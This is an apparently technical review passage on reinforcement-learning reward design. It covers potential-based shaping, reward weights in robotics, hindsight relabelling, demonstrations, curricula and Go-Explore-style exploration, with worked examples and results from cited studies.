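To guide the revisions, a program measured reward and success in a trial run of 500 episodes. It warned of accumulated bonuses when reward was high but success was low, and of weak shaping when both were low. The model used its old code, the measurements and the warnings to write a new function. In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first function gave the agent a bonus at every step for holding the key, and the agent succeeded in 29 per cent of trial episodes. The model removed that bonus, and after further revisions and full training the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

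It is unclear how much of the gain came from the diagnosis. When the model received only the measurements, success fell to 68.6 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without any warning about the particular function, brought success back to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent, which was not significantly different from the full method. Wang and colleagues then gave the one-attempt condition the same instructions and tested three language models on both tasks. Revision raised average success in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple testing. Much of the gain may therefore come from telling the model in advance not to reward every step.

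The warnings could also cause harm. Hopper has no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, flagged the high reward as possible cheating and issued the same warning every time. The model then removed useful parts of the reward. The resulting agents averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same number of episodes.

### How much the weights matter in robotics

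Robot designers usually want a machine to finish its task and also to move smoothly or save energy. They add up several reward terms, each with a weight, and the balance can decide whether the robot learns anything. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, measured this with the reward

r = (1 − w) × task term + w × behaviour term

On four simulated manipulation tasks, the behaviour term penalised jerky motion, effort and abrupt changes of action. SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous control, were trained with the term's weight, w, at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, using three seeds each. Even a weight of 0.25 substantially reduced the average success rate, to 62.1 per cent.

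They then trained the same algorithms on the task term alone until progress levelled off, before gradually raising w to 0.25. Success rose to 97.6 per cent. The average reward under the full formula also rose, from 0.282 to 0.349, so failure was not the better policy under that formula. When training used the full reward from the start, the penalties discouraged the movements the robot needed to discover the task, and training settled on a local optimum, as it had with the arm that kept hold of its brick. The results come from only three seeds, but the difference is large.

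*Trajectory First* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot that has to press a button. Policies trained with a much larger penalty for collisions avoided touching anything and received almost no reward. When training began from movements that already reached the button, all policies solved the task under the same penalty.

The weights on reward terms sometimes appear to make training unstable. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied a penalty for abrupt actions in a task where a flying robot hooks an object. The rewards for hooking had a total weight of 0.6. With penalty weights of 0.2 and 2.0, the robot moved very smoothly but failed to learn the task. With a weight of 0.02, it succeeded, but performance became unstable late in training. A version of the penalty with a threshold worked at all three weights. *Agent-Driven Autonomous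 Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) reports more than 70 experiments that an AI agent ran on a simulated four-legged robot. Harsh penalties made policies collapse immediately, and every episode ended with the robot's body touching the ground. Moderate penalties gave much better results, although the agent often changed several settings between runs.

Large positive rewards can also slow training. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained a simulated human arm to reach targets. In one task, raising the bonus for success from 8 to 50 and then to 100 did not reduce the success rate, but it increased training from 12 million steps to 17 million and then 24 million. The best balance of rewards can also change during training. *AtomicRL* (2026) found that frequent rewards for progress helped a robot arm while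 it rarely succeeded but could later interfere with finishing the task, and therefore gradually reduced their weight.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that the best reward weights and the best learning settings, such as the algorithm's step size, depend on each other. A weight that fails with one set of settings may therefore work with another, and tests that vary only the weights can make a reward look more fragile than it is. Some robot tasks are also less sensitive to the weights. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same weights for all its manipulation tasks and found that moderate changes made little difference. Success had a weight of 1 and the penalties on movement had weights of 0.01 or less, so the penalties may have been too small to conflict much with success. The range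 of positions from which the robot started mattered most.

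## Limits of potential-based shaping with neural networks

The 1999 theorem shows that potential-based shaping does not change how policies rank by return, but it does not cover what happens during training. A learner starts from arbitrary estimates, tries a limited number of episodes and usually stops before its estimates converge. A potential can affect each of these stages. In practice, it is also easy to break the theorem's conditions without noticing.

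### The potential of the last state

When the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of N steps are added up, the potentials in the middle cancel, as before. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The learner can influence where the episode ends, but not its starting state s₀. Forbes and colleagues explain that the first term can therefore change which policy is best.

Suppose a robot steps to a junction, then steps either to the goal, for a reward of 1, or into a ditch beside it, for a reward of 0. Both end the episode, and γ is 0.9. The designer bases the potential on closeness to the goal, giving the start 0.5, the junction 1 and the ditch 2. The designer sets the goal's potential to 0 because it ends the episode, but forgets that the ditch does too. Under the task reward alone, the discounted return is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for entering the ditch. With shaping, the first step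 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The step to the goal then earns 1 − 1 = 0, for a discounted return of 0.4, while the step into the ditch earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, for a discounted return of 1.12, so the best policy is now to enter the ditch.

If the ditch also has a potential of 0, stepping into it gives a reward of −1 and a total return of −0.5. The return for reaching the goal is then 0.9 higher, as in the original task. Forbes and colleagues credit this rule, that any state ending an episode has zero potential, to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. A shared nonzero constant is safe only if all episodes have the same length, since otherwise γᴺ depends on when the learner finishes.

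*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) extends the zero-potential rule to episodes that the training program cuts off after a fixed number of steps. This suits a learner that treats the cut-off as a real ending. Some programs instead treat it as an interruption and bootstrap from the value estimate of the last state. That estimate already has the potential subtracted, so setting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

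### A baseline for policy gradients

In a policy gradient method, each action contributes ∇log π(a|s) × G to the update. The first factor is the direction in which the network's weights must move to make action a more probable in state s, and G is the return that followed. Counted from state s, the shaping rewards telescope to −Φ(s) if the potential is zero at the end. The method therefore multiplies by G − Φ(s) instead of G, which amounts to subtracting a baseline that depends on the state alone. Averaged over the actions the policy might choose, the subtracted part vanishes:

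Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use this argument to show that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient exactly as it was. A failed episode with no task reward used to produce no update at all. With shaping it produces one, but the contribution of the potential has no direction on average.

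The variance of the update does change. For a single decision with a single adjustable weight, Gupta and colleagues show that shaping alters the variance by

E[ (∇log π)² (Φ² − 2ΦG) ]

This is positive whenever Φ is more than twice the return of every action. They point out that a potential Ng and colleagues recommended, V* (the value of a state under the best policy), can easily be that high while the policy is still mediocre.

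In the corridor, the choice of potential can nearly double the variance of the policy update or reduce it to zero. Under the coin-tossing policy, moving right from B returns 0.603 on average and moving left returns 0.153. Suppose each action returns exactly its average, and one weight controls the choice, with ∇log π equal to 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. Without shaping, the update is 0.30 after a move right and −0.08 after a move left, with a mean of 0.11 and a variance of 0.036. If the potential is V*, which is 0.9 in B, the update is −0.15 after a move right and 0.37 after a move left. The mean is the same, but the variance rises to 0.068, and sampling a move right makes that move less probable. If the potential is instead 0.378, the value of B under the present policy, both updates equal the mean and the variance is zero.

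PPO and most other current methods already subtract a learned value estimate when computing the advantage. Once that estimate is accurate for the shaped task, it equals V − Φ, and the potential cancels out of the advantage. The potential can still help before then, because it helps bootstrapped value estimates much as it helps a Q-table.

Finite samples cause a related problem in reward-robust training, in which an adversary searches a set of plausible rewards for the one that makes the policy perform worst. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a set contains many rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and so rank all policies identically. Sampling error gives the adversary a nonzero estimated gradient between these rewards even though the expected gradient is zero, so it wastes updates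 moving among them. Removing the duplicates improved returns in the paper's experiments.

### Starting values and the constant shift

In Q-learning, shaping with a potential is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values, so its effect also depends on what those values were before shaping. Müller and Kudenko showed this on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Even with the optimal value function V* as the potential, learning failed to converge within 100,000 steps when all Q-values started at −1 or at 1. It converged quickly when they started at 0, though performance took much longer to settle.

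The first update of each action explains the difference. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, a step with total reward R′ has the target R′ + γQ₀. The action's value therefore rises if R′ is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. With V* as the potential, the best action in any cell brings exactly 0 and every other action brings less. Take γ as 0.95, the value in their later grid experiments:

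- If Q-values start at 1, the threshold is 0.05. Even the best action falls short of it and loses value, so the learner moves on to the others and has to try everything repeatedly.
- If they start at −1, the threshold is −0.05. In a cell 40 steps from the goal, a step in the wrong direction brings about −0.013, so its value rises and the learner repeats the mistake.
- If they start at 0, wrong actions lose value, but the best action stays level with those the learner hasn't tried.

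A starting value slightly below 0 separates all three kinds of action. Müller and Kudenko report that 0.01 solved the problem. They explain this by saying that starting values should slightly underestimate the best actions, but that explanation fits −0.01 better.

A neural network's starting values are hard to set, so they propose shifting the potential instead. Adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward for every step between such states. If r is the ordinary reward per step, choosing

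b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

makes an action's value rise on the first update exactly when the original shaping reward is positive.

The cost appears at the end of the episode, where the potential has to remain zero. Suppose each step costs 1, γ is 0.95 and Q-values start at 0. Then b is 1 and the constant is −20, so any step that ends the episode brings an extra reward of 20. This includes a step on which time runs out. The learner's position on the grid does not tell it how much time is left, so it may credit the 20 to the cell it happened to be in. In this version of the grid task, some of the five runs kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. Runs either converged very quickly or did not converge at all within the 250,000 training steps. (An entropy reward can also make ending an episode look better or worse, as a later section describes.)

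Müller and Kudenko then tested the shift with deep Q-learning. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, each step gives a reward of −1, and the potential was based on speed. Among the shifts they tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably. The best policies came from b = 1, the formula's suggested value when Q₀ is near 0. The runs differed little and did not get stuck at cut-offs. In cart-pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, shifts of zero or below helped, and positive shifts left performance close to zero. A positive shift adds a reward for dropping the pole, which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and b = 1, while each step of balancing earns about 2. The best policy still balances the pole, but a learner whose value estimates start near zero has to discover that the small rewards eventually add up to more.

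### When progress earns a negative reward

The size of the potential matters as well as its offset. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the learner is in a state with a potential of 10. If it moves to a state whose potential is higher by δ, the shaping reward is

0.99(10 + δ) − 10 = 0.99δ − 0.1

which is negative for any gain below about 0.10. A gain of 0.05, for instance, earns −0.05. In general the gain has to exceed Φ(1 − γ)/γ, so the higher the potential, the more progress a single step must make to earn anything. With negative potentials the problem is reversed. At a potential of −10, slipping back by 0.05 earns +0.05.

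None of this changes the best policy. Standing still at a potential of 10 gives a shaping reward of −0.1, so a small gain is still better than no gain. But to a learner whose Q-values start at zero, actions it hasn't tried look better than the small gain. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by raising a fixed number, 32 in their experiments, to the power of the potential. The smallest gain that earns a positive reward then no longer depends on the current state.

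Multiplying the potential by a larger number isn't a general solution either. If the goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of zero, entering it from a state with a potential of 10 gives a shaped reward of 1 − 10 = −9. If Q-values start at zero, the learner's first success lowers the value of the action that achieved it. To avoid this, the potential next to the goal has to be below 1.

The evidence from a larger task is more favourable. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated two-legged robot to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward favoured following the command and penalised effort and jerky movement. They added three terms that encouraged an upright body, a certain height and well-aligned legs. At every step, the robot received each term's value in the direct version and the change in that value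 in the potential-based version.

Over ten runs of each kind, potential-based terms led to slightly higher returns and what Jeon and colleagues call a marginal gain in learning speed. Consistency improved more, with the variance between runs at the end of training being 0.946 with potential-based terms, 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with neither. Potential-based terms were also far less sensitive than direct terms when the researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. A heavily weighted direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

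However, the version they tested does not fully satisfy the theorem. Discounting inside the potential term made learning unstable, so they used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while keeping PPO's discount factor at 0.99, and accepted the loss of strict policy invariance. The plain difference leaves a small extra reward at every step, here a hundredth of the potential. Even when the term's weight is raised tenfold, this extra reward is only a tenth of the term's value, whereas the tuned direct version adds the full value or more. This may explain some of the robustness. The study covers only one simulated robot, but it suggests that a potential can make reward weights easier to choose even when it barely speeds up learning.

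### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential requires knowledge of the task before training starts. Designers may prefer one that improves as the learner gains experience. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved that a changing potential also preserves the best policies if the extra reward is

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in use when the learner leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ the one in use when it arrives in s′. The sum still telescopes, because the learner's next departure subtracts the same number that its arrival added. If a state's potential were 1 on arrival and 3 on departure, the two would not cancel, and the learner would lose 2 simply because the potential had been updated in between.

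Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the learner's own current value estimate, multiplied by a number η, as the potential. The target in Q-learning becomes

r + γ(1 + η) max Q(s′, a′) − η max Q(s, a)

so the state the learner is leaving now also enters its own target. For a table of Q-values, they prove that repeated updates converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Within that range, each update shrinks the largest difference between any two tables by at least the factor |η| + γ|1 + η|, which is below 1. The final Q-values in each state are all lower than the originals by the same amount, which preserves the best action.

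With γ at 0.99, the upper limit on η is about 0.005, but the best overall value across 40 Atari games was about 2, some 400 times higher. Performance deteriorated above that value. Adamczyk and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 10 million steps with five seeds per setting. Scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and fell in 6. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit because they use the best of six non-zero values of η for each game.

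Another of their results helps explain why such large values can work. For the simplest form of value learning, this shaping is equivalent to ordinary learning with the step size multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by the same factor. The proven limit assumes that each update replaces the old estimate entirely, but in practice a learner moves only a small part of the way towards its target. Setting η to 2 would then resemble tripling the step size, which can speed up learning until the steps become too large. The equivalence does not hold exactly for deep Q-learning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

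Some extra rewards shrink as the learner explores because they are given for novelty. Forbes and colleagues convert such bonuses into a potential-based form by subtracting each one before the episode ends, with an adjustment for discounting. For example, with γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 is offset ten steps later by subtracting about 1.11. Their proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on actions the learner takes afterwards. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the learner from settling on a policy that neglected the task to collect bonuses.

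*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026) reviews what theory guarantees for shaping that changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem constrains which policies are optimal, but it doesn't predict how a learner behaves in finite time. When a neural network is trained with bootstrapping and stored experience, every change in the potential also changes the network's training targets. The theorem doesn't cover this effect, which adds to the moving-target problem described in the first section.

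Many algorithms store transitions and reuse them much later, when the potential may have changed. If the program keeps the old potential for the state the learner left but computes a new one for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel, and shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Recomputing both with the latest potential makes the shaping valid, but each later change to the potential creates a different shaped task. The learner is then solving a sequence of tasks that share the same best policy but have different Q-values. Bahrpeyma found no general result on how fast a potential can change before this destabilises learning.

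### Learning how far to trust a designer's reward

Even a correct potential keeps guiding the learner badly if the designer's idea was bad. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed a method, BARFI, that learns how much weight the designer's extra reward deserves. It trains the policy on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × extra reward

where the three functions φ are adjustable. Training has two levels. The inner level improves the policy under this combined reward. The outer level measures how much task reward the resulting policy earns and adjusts the functions to increase it. If the extra reward leads the policy astray, the outer level can reduce φ₃ to zero or make it negative.

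To make these adjustments, the program needs to know how the trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly. Once the inner level has converged, the policy update is zero. A small change in φ disturbs that balance, and the policy's parameters θ must shift just enough to restore it:

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A

Here A measures how the update changes with φ, and H measures how it changes with θ. The program approximates the inverse of H with a short series, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The outer level also penalises a high discount factor in the inner level. Without this penalty, the outer level might make no use of the extra reward, since the task reward alone has the same best policy. The penalty favours rewards from which a learner with a low discount factor can learn the task.

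The table compares BARFI with adding the extra reward directly and with using it as a potential. The maximum score in cart-pole is 500, and in Mountain Car a score near 1 is close to the best possible.

| Task and extra reward | BARFI | Added directly | Used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, for copying a good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Cart-pole, for copying a bad policy | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
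| Mountain Car, for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car, for high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was never far from the best result, while adding the reward directly worked only when the advice was good. The last column is weak evidence against potential-based shaping. In cart-pole and in the first Mountain Car test, the extra reward depended on the action, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold in that case. Such shaping can penalise a learner for following good advice and can likewise steer it away from bad advice. The comparison did not include the correction that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed for this problem in 2003.

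In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal, the researchers added 50 for every visit to the central cell, which encourages a learner to circle there. BARFI learned to penalise that cell instead. The researchers also trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with an extra reward that penalised effort. All methods learned with the usual penalty, but with a penalty four times as large, only BARFI and a variant of it made progress over 15 trials.

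These results don't include a proof that the shaping preserves the best policy. Among the 21 entries for changing additive rewards that Bahrpeyma tabulated, none both adjusted the shaping according to measured task return and preserved the best policy exactly, though he notes that nothing in theory rules out doing both. BARFI's derivation assumes that the inner level converges, but the program stops it after a fixed number of updates. The method can correct a misleading reward if the learner is reasonably stable, but it has no guarantee for a learner that diverges.

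## Learning from sparse rewards without changing them

A designer can also leave the reward function alone and change the learner's experience. The methods in this section change which goal an attempt counts towards, what data the learner trains on, where its episodes begin, or which policy gathers the data. Most of these methods need something that shaping doesn't, such as a simulator that can restore a saved state, and several can also destabilise training. Raising or lowering the initial Q-values, described earlier, has a similar purpose. Later sections cover two more options, leaving entropy out of the value estimates and clipping updates asymmetrically.

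### Relabelling failed attempts

Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to a target 30 cm to its right. The reward is 0 for a step that leaves the box within 7 cm of the target and −1 for any other step. In one short episode, the arm knocks the box only 12 cm and then pulls back. Hindsight experience replay stores this episode twice, once with the original target and once with the box's final position as the target.

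| Step | Box position afterwards | Reward, target at 30 cm | Reward, target at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the gripper | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| Approach the box | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| Hit the box | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |
| Pull back | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

The rewards in the first copy don't show that hitting the box was useful. In the second, the hit earns more than the steps before it, and bootstrapping then raises the values of the two steps that led to it. The policy and the Q-function both take the target as an input, so what the network learns about pushing a box 12 cm also affects its estimates for 30 cm. The same rule computes the reward from the state and the target in both copies. Changing the target afterwards is legitimate because the target influences how the arm moves, but not how the box responds. However, the arm chose its actions while aiming for a different target, so the method needs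 an off-policy algorithm.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, tested this with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control. A simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a target in the air. DDPG alone solved none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly over five seeds. The best substitute targets were positions the object reached later in the same episode, with four or eight for each stored step. Performance fell with more than eight, because too little of the data still had its original target. The researchers also clipped the Q-learning targets to the range of possible returns, here −50 to 0, which prevents the runaway estimates described in the first section. On a physical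 robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the observations.

The same paper compared sparse and shaped rewards. The shaped versions had the form

λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

where d and d′ are the object's distances from the target before and after the step. With λ at 1 this pays for progress, and with λ at 0 it penalises the remaining distance. Neither plain DDPG nor DDPG with relabelling solved any task with these rewards. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, since a clumsy push in the wrong direction cost it reward. This is weaker evidence against shaping than it may appear. The distance reward replaced the task reward instead of adding to it, so the experiment did not test potential-based shaping as Ng and colleagues defined it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also point out that the shaped rewards that had worked for manipulation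 were more complicated than theirs.

Relabelling doesn't help when the arm never touches the object. The substitute goal is then the object's starting position, so every action earns 0 and the learner can't tell them apart. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this in the lifting task by starting half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, 2026) reports success rates below 11 per cent on manipulation tasks with ordinary relabelling, and up to 90 per cent when gripper positions were also used as substitute goals. That version is close to shaping because it rewards the robot for reaching the object as well as for moving it.

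The goal description can also include more than the task requires. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) examines what happens when the goal is the whole state, including the robot's joint positions and velocities, although success depends only on the objects. Relabelling can also overestimate the value of actions whose outcomes are random. If the same shot sends a puck left half the time and right half the time, every relabelled episode with a target on the left shows the shot succeeding, even though it misses that target half the time.

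For robots that follow written instructions, there is no simple formula for turning a final state into a goal. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used a vision-language model to watch a video of a failed attempt and write the instruction that the robot did carry out. They combined this relabelling with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each attempt against others at the same instruction and therefore learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. At first, a real robot arm never managed to put a green container in a bowl. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56 per cent of the time with relabelling and 22 per cent without. In simulation, relabelling matched the final performance of plain GRPO with about a fifth of the attempts and also beat a learned reward for progress.

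To check that the gain came from accurate labels, Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts, and success at closing a microwave fell from 94 per cent to 0. The exact correction for off-policy data divides the probability of each action under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. The median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², so most of the data had almost no weight, and training with this correction did worse than plain GRPO. Correcting only for the current step introduces some bias but kept training stable. The method still depends on varied failures, because a robot that repeats the same mistake gives the model little to relabel.

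### Demonstrations in the learner's data

A person can demonstrate successes that a robot is unlikely to find on its own. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) recorded 100 demonstrations of block stacking in virtual reality and stored them separately from the robot's own experience. Each update of DDPG with relabelling used 1,024 steps from that experience and 128 from the demonstrations.

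They also added a term to the policy update that penalises the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. Like an entropy loss term, it is not added to the reward. A filter switches the term off wherever the policy's own action has a higher estimated value than the demonstrator's, which lets the robot improve on the demonstrator. In one variant, some episodes also began from states taken from the demonstrations.

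The table gives success rates in per cent. The agent receives the sparse reward only when every block is in place, while the per-block reward also rises with each correctly placed block.

| Blocks and reward | Relabelling alone | Copying alone | With demonstrations | With demonstrations and their start states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, sparse | 0 | 1 | 99 | 89 |
| 4, sparse | – | – | 1 | 54 |
| 4, per block | 0 | 0 | 91 | 73 |
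| 5, per block | – | – | 49 | 50 |
| 6, per block | – | – | 4 | 32 |

The experiments with five and six blocks used the per-block reward, so their results do not show what demonstrations can do with a fully sparse reward. The five-block result also comes from only two runs, and the six-block result from one. With the per-block reward and no copying term, the robot added one block to a four-block tower and then stopped, since another attempt might knock down what it had already built. Popov and colleagues' arm had stopped at grasping for a similar reason.

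Copying demonstrations first and then applying reinforcement learning worked no better than copying alone. The policy began with sensible weights, but updates based on poor initial value estimates destroyed it within the first epoch. Starting episodes from demonstration states shifts the data towards late stages of the task and, as Nair and colleagues observed, inflates the Q-values unrealistically. This may be why it reduced success with three blocks, even though it helped with six.

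Researchers training physical robots now often let a person intervene. In the HIL-SERL method, an operator watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong, and marks success or failure. According to *SLOPE* (2026), the program stores these corrections with the demonstrations, separately from the robot's own experience. The main drawback is the amount of the operator's time this takes. *UniIntervene* (2026), which automates part of the intervention, reports 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, with average success up by 8.6 per cent. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reached 89.67 per cent average success on five tasks, but on some of them automated help alone produced no further successes and a person had to step in. Operators may also make bad corrections, so *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) tries to identify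 the states where copying the operator is better than trusting the Q-values.

### Easier starts, goals and physics

A curriculum makes a task easier at first and then restores its difficulty. Consider the first section's task, which has one correct sequence of twenty two-way choices, and suppose each attempt starts with the first nineteen choices already made correctly. The learner needs two attempts on average to find the last choice. Once it has learned that choice, attempts start after eighteen correct choices, and it again needs two on average. If one success is enough to learn each choice, the whole sequence takes about forty attempts instead of about a million, and the reward never changes.

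*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) automated this for robots, moving the start farther from the goal as the policy improved. The method finds new starting states by taking short random walks from earlier ones. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) surveys this family of methods, including some that keep the starting state and vary the goal. One trains a network to propose goals on which the learner already earns some minimum return, so that it can learn something from each goal.

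Changing the starting state affects which states the network sees most often, but not which action is best in any given state, because the rewards and the effects of actions stay the same. A policy trained only near a known solution may be unable to recover after leaving it. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) identifies this weakness in curricula for language-model agents, in which the starting points all lie along successful reference runs.

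Randløv proposed in 2000 to change the physics of the problem. For example, a designer could start with a simulated bicycle that tends to right itself and remove that help in stages. The best action can change with the physics, because a rider can safely ignore a small lean on a self-righting bicycle but has to correct it on an ordinary one. Training therefore has to end under the true physics, and each change along the way makes some value estimates out of date. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) also varied the physics, but to prepare policies for a real robot that no simulator matches exactly. It used hindsight replay so that the reward could remain sparse.

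Choosing the starting state is especially easy with language models, since a program can paste part of a correct solution into the prompt. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trained models to finish such partial solutions and then tested them on the full problems. With equal computation, accuracy on hard problems was 45 per cent higher than the baselines for one model and 30 per cent higher for another. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the difficulty of a problem by changing how much of the solution is given. A model that almost never solves a problem alone will almost always solve it if given enough of the solution, and at some length in between, GRPO gets a useful mixture of successes and failures. The right length changes as the model improves, so a schedule fixed at the start soon becomes unsuitable.

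### Returning before exploring

These curricula usually require knowing where success lies. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, a learner has to discover that itself. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes earlier failures to two problems. A learner can lose track of promising places it once reached, and its random exploratory actions can prevent it from returning to them.

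Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of visited states. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen image to a coarse version and groups states that look alike into one cell. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It restores the saved state of the game, which takes it back there without any risk of dying on the way.
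3. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the route to a known cell if the new route is shorter or scores higher.

The result is a list of actions that may work only once, since a slight delay could ruin it. In a second phase, PPO or a similar algorithm learns a policy from the best routes, starting near the end of each and working backwards, while the game randomly repeats some actions to disrupt the policy. The final policy averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for people. When the cells used the character's room, position, keys and level instead of shrunken images, the average was 1,731,645. This knowledge of the game raised the score greatly, but the method used it to guide the search and left the reward unchanged.

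Go-Explore also solved a simulated task in which a robot was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Its final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a novelty bonus and the same grouping of states as Go-Explore also found none, even though it received bonuses for touching the object.

The search can suffer if cells are too coarse, because the program treats new situations as old ones, or too fine, because the archive fills with near-duplicates. Training on a good route may also fail to produce a good policy. In the game Gravitar, the search found routes that averaged 13,385 points, but the policies trained from them averaged 7,588. Where a program can't restore saved states, a policy has to travel back to the chosen cell. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested such a policy, which averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's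 Revenge when the method used knowledge of the game.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, replace the archive with a group of game copies that explore in parallel. Each copy acts randomly for a few steps. A copy that loses a life restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score, and ties go to the copy in the least familiar state. They measure familiarity by training one network to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed. A large error suggests that the search has rarely seen the state. Without knowledge of the games' layouts, their final policies averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall!, where the comparable version of Go-Explore had scored about 6,950.

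They also solved three tasks with a simulated hand from camera images, with success rates of 95 to 100 per cent. During the search, the hand received an extra reward of 1 for first touching the relevant object. PPO then trained the final policies on the task reward alone, so the extra reward could affect which routes PPO started from but not what counted as success. This training took far more frames than the search. The measure of unfamiliarity also has a weakness, because random noise on the screen can keep looking new however often the search encounters it.

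### One policy to explore, another to do the task

Using a separate policy to explore can also keep a novelty bonus out of the final policy's reward. A common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. It falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth, so if a learner adds it to its reward, its value estimates keep going out of date. The designer also has to choose the bonus's scale λ and how fast it fades.

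Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train an exploration policy on the task reward plus λ times the bonus. A second policy learns from the data the first one gathers, using only the task reward. They tested this in two environments with several algorithms, including deep Q-learning and A2C, a policy gradient method with learned value estimates. DeepSea is a grid with a goal in the far corner, so seeking novelty also leads towards the reward. In Hallway, the goal may lie partway along a corridor, and the learner earns most by staying there instead of looking for new places.

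To measure stability, they varied both λ, from 0.01 to 100, and how fast the bonus faded. The ordinary learners were highly sensitive to both and failed to learn at many settings. On a 10 × 10 DeepSea grid, the two-policy versions of A2C and deep Q-learning came close to the best possible return at almost every λ, while the two-policy version of PPO remained sensitive to large values. In Hallway, no method learned much when λ was very large or very small, though the two-policy versions of A2C and PPO were slightly more robust.

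Separating the two policies did not consistently raise returns. With the bonus based on visit counts, two-policy A2C had a higher average return over training than ordinary A2C in four of the eleven tasks and a lower one in six, although in two of those six the difference was only 0.01. Three of the four gains were in the longer Hallway tasks. In some of the harder tasks, two-policy learners reached high returns with up to 40 per cent fewer episodes, but two-policy deep Q-learning did badly in all the Hallway tasks.

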